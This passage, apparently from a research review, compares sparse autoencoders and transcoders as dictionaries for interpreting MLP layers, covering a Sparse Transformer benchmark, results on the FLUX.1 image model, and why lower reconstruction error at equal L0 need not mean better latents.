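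It is also less clear what a dictionary should recover in an ordinary model. In the Sparse Transformer, a dictionary should copy the neurons because they are interpretable. In Gemma and Llama, many latents also copy neurons, but those neurons may be polysemantic. Shabalin and Piotrowski doubt that dictionary learning can separate concepts that the neurons of a single layer hold in superposition. If they are right, transcoders could be very good at finding an MLP's neurons, as the results on the Sparse Transformer suggest, and still fail to separate concepts in superposition, which is what researchers originally wanted dictionaries to do.

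Korznikov and colleagues have already built a model that could test this. They trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer, which it did with an error of 0.078. They estimate that each of its neurons mixes about 150 of the original ones. The four strongest influences on one neuron involved body parts, verbs after "they", words after "together" and expressions of time. They used this copy to study how polysemantic neurons arise, but an SAE and a transcoder could also be trained on it. The copy is much closer to a real MLP than the sparse layer is, and the results could still be checked against the original 8,192 neurons. The transcoder might recover those neurons, or it might just copy the 1,024 mixed ones.

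In such a test, a match score based on the single closest latent would be low for a neuron that a dictionary represents without copying exactly. Shabalin and Piotrowski found in toy models that a network narrower than the one it imitates can represent a neuron in this way. The Sparse Transformer experiments avoid the problem by giving each dictionary exactly as many latents as there are neurons, but nobody knows the right number for an ordinary model.

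Scale is another limitation. As Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge, a five-layer model of children's stories has no features for abstract reasoning or broad world knowledge. Their sparse model also needed eight times as many neurons per layer as an ordinary one with about the same loss. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for models whose weights are mostly zero. With the number of parameters held constant, more zeros made the models easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. To explain an existing dense model this way, researchers have to link its representations to those of the sparse model, and the Sparse Transformer has no such link to a model that people use.

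Unlike a sparse probe, the Sparse Transformer tests the decoder and covers every neuron in the layer, including those for which nobody has labelled data. But the match score doesn't show how many latents a probe would need to detect a given concept. A perfect transcoder would have the same probing score as the neurons it copied, and that score could be low for a concept such as "sad story" if the model spreads it over hundreds of specific neurons. Running sparse probes on these dictionaries would show whether better recovery leads to better probing on real text. Chanin could check this only on artificial data.

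### Matched dictionaries on an image-generation model

*DifFRACT* compares SAEs and transcoders on FLUX.1[schnell], a large text-to-image model not designed to be sparse. FLUX is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture over several steps, four in this case. In its first 19 layers, image tokens and text tokens have separate MLPs and exchange information only through attention.

The comparison covers six MLPs, one per stream at each of layers 6, 12 and 18. For each MLP, the researchers trained three transcoders and three output SAEs with different sparsity penalties. According to the *DifFRACT* model card, the transcoders and SAEs have the same architecture, with 49,152 latents and an extra input for the current denoising step.

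At equal L0, the transcoders' reconstruction error was "comparable or modestly better" on all six MLPs. The paper plots the results as curves and doesn't quantify the gap. Each curve has only three points, and the sparsity penalty doesn't fix L0 exactly, so comparing the two at equal L0 requires interpolation. A small lead on any one MLP is therefore weak evidence. The six results together are more informative, because the transcoders did not clearly lose on any MLP even though they had to predict a vector that the SAEs received as input.

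The absolute errors varied far more between streams than between types of dictionary. With the default penalty, the image transcoders at layers 6 and 12 left about 28% of the variance unexplained, with an L0 of 138 and 192 respectively. The text transcoders at the same layers left less than 1%. The paper attributes this to the text MLPs transforming their inputs less drastically. Padding may also contribute, because FLUX pads every prompt to 512 tokens, and most of the text vectors in the training data come from this padding. If padding is easy to reconstruct, the three text comparisons are weak evidence of how well either dictionary handles words.

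Giving the transcoder the denoising step as an input also made a large difference in the text stream. Without it, the error at layer 6 roughly doubled, and the transcoder at layer 12 needed 3.5 to 5.3 times as many active latents for a similar error. A choice unrelated to the training target can thus matter more than the choice between an SAE and a transcoder, so it was important to give both the same extra input.

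### What reconstruction at equal L0 can miss

A lower error at the same L0 doesn't show that a dictionary has better latents. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), SAEs trained with too low an L0 on artificial data had lower errors than an SAE built from the true features.

For example, suppose two features, u and v, are perpendicular and have length one. They occur together half the time, and each occurs alone a quarter of the time. Each dictionary has two latents but can use only one at a time.

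| Present | Error with latents u and v | Error with latents u and (u + v)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0 |
| Only u | 0 | 0 |
| Only v | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The second dictionary has no latent for v, yet its average error is a quarter of the first one's. The Sparse Transformer results fit this pattern, since both kinds of dictionary matched the true neurons less well when k was 4 than when it was 8. For FLUX, nobody knows the true L0, so modestly better reconstruction could come from better latents or from latents that mix features in ways that reduce error.

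Reconstruction error covers the whole output of the MLP, including the parts that have no labels, and it tests the decoder, which circuit analysis relies on. *DifFRACT* replaced 32 MLPs with transcoders at once, and the model's final internal representation of the image had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with the original. The pictures kept their overall composition but differed in fine details. This shows that the transcoders are usable, but there is no equivalent figure for the SAEs, so it doesn't show which is better.

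The paper's experiments on editing images don't compare the two types of dictionary either. FLUX tends to draw a stop sign red even if the prompt asks for a white one. To correct such errors, the researchers suppressed a latent for red along with three others, which they chose in several ways. Choosing them from a circuit gave the requested colour in 82.1% of images, and choosing latents that tend to fire with the red one gave it in 76.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Using the circuit destroyed the object less often, in 13.8% of images compared with 21.7%. Someone with an SAE could use the second method, but all the latents in this experiment came from transcoders.

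A low error also does not mean that a person could find a named concept in a few latents. At layer 12, the researchers found image latents for cat eyes, bicycles and hands gripping objects. At layer 18, most of the text latents they examined fired on the token that marks the end of the prompt, and few responded to particular words. The text transcoder at that layer still reconstructed its MLP's output at least about as well as the SAEs did. A sparse probe for a concept such as food would test directly whether one of the transcoder's latents tracks that concept.
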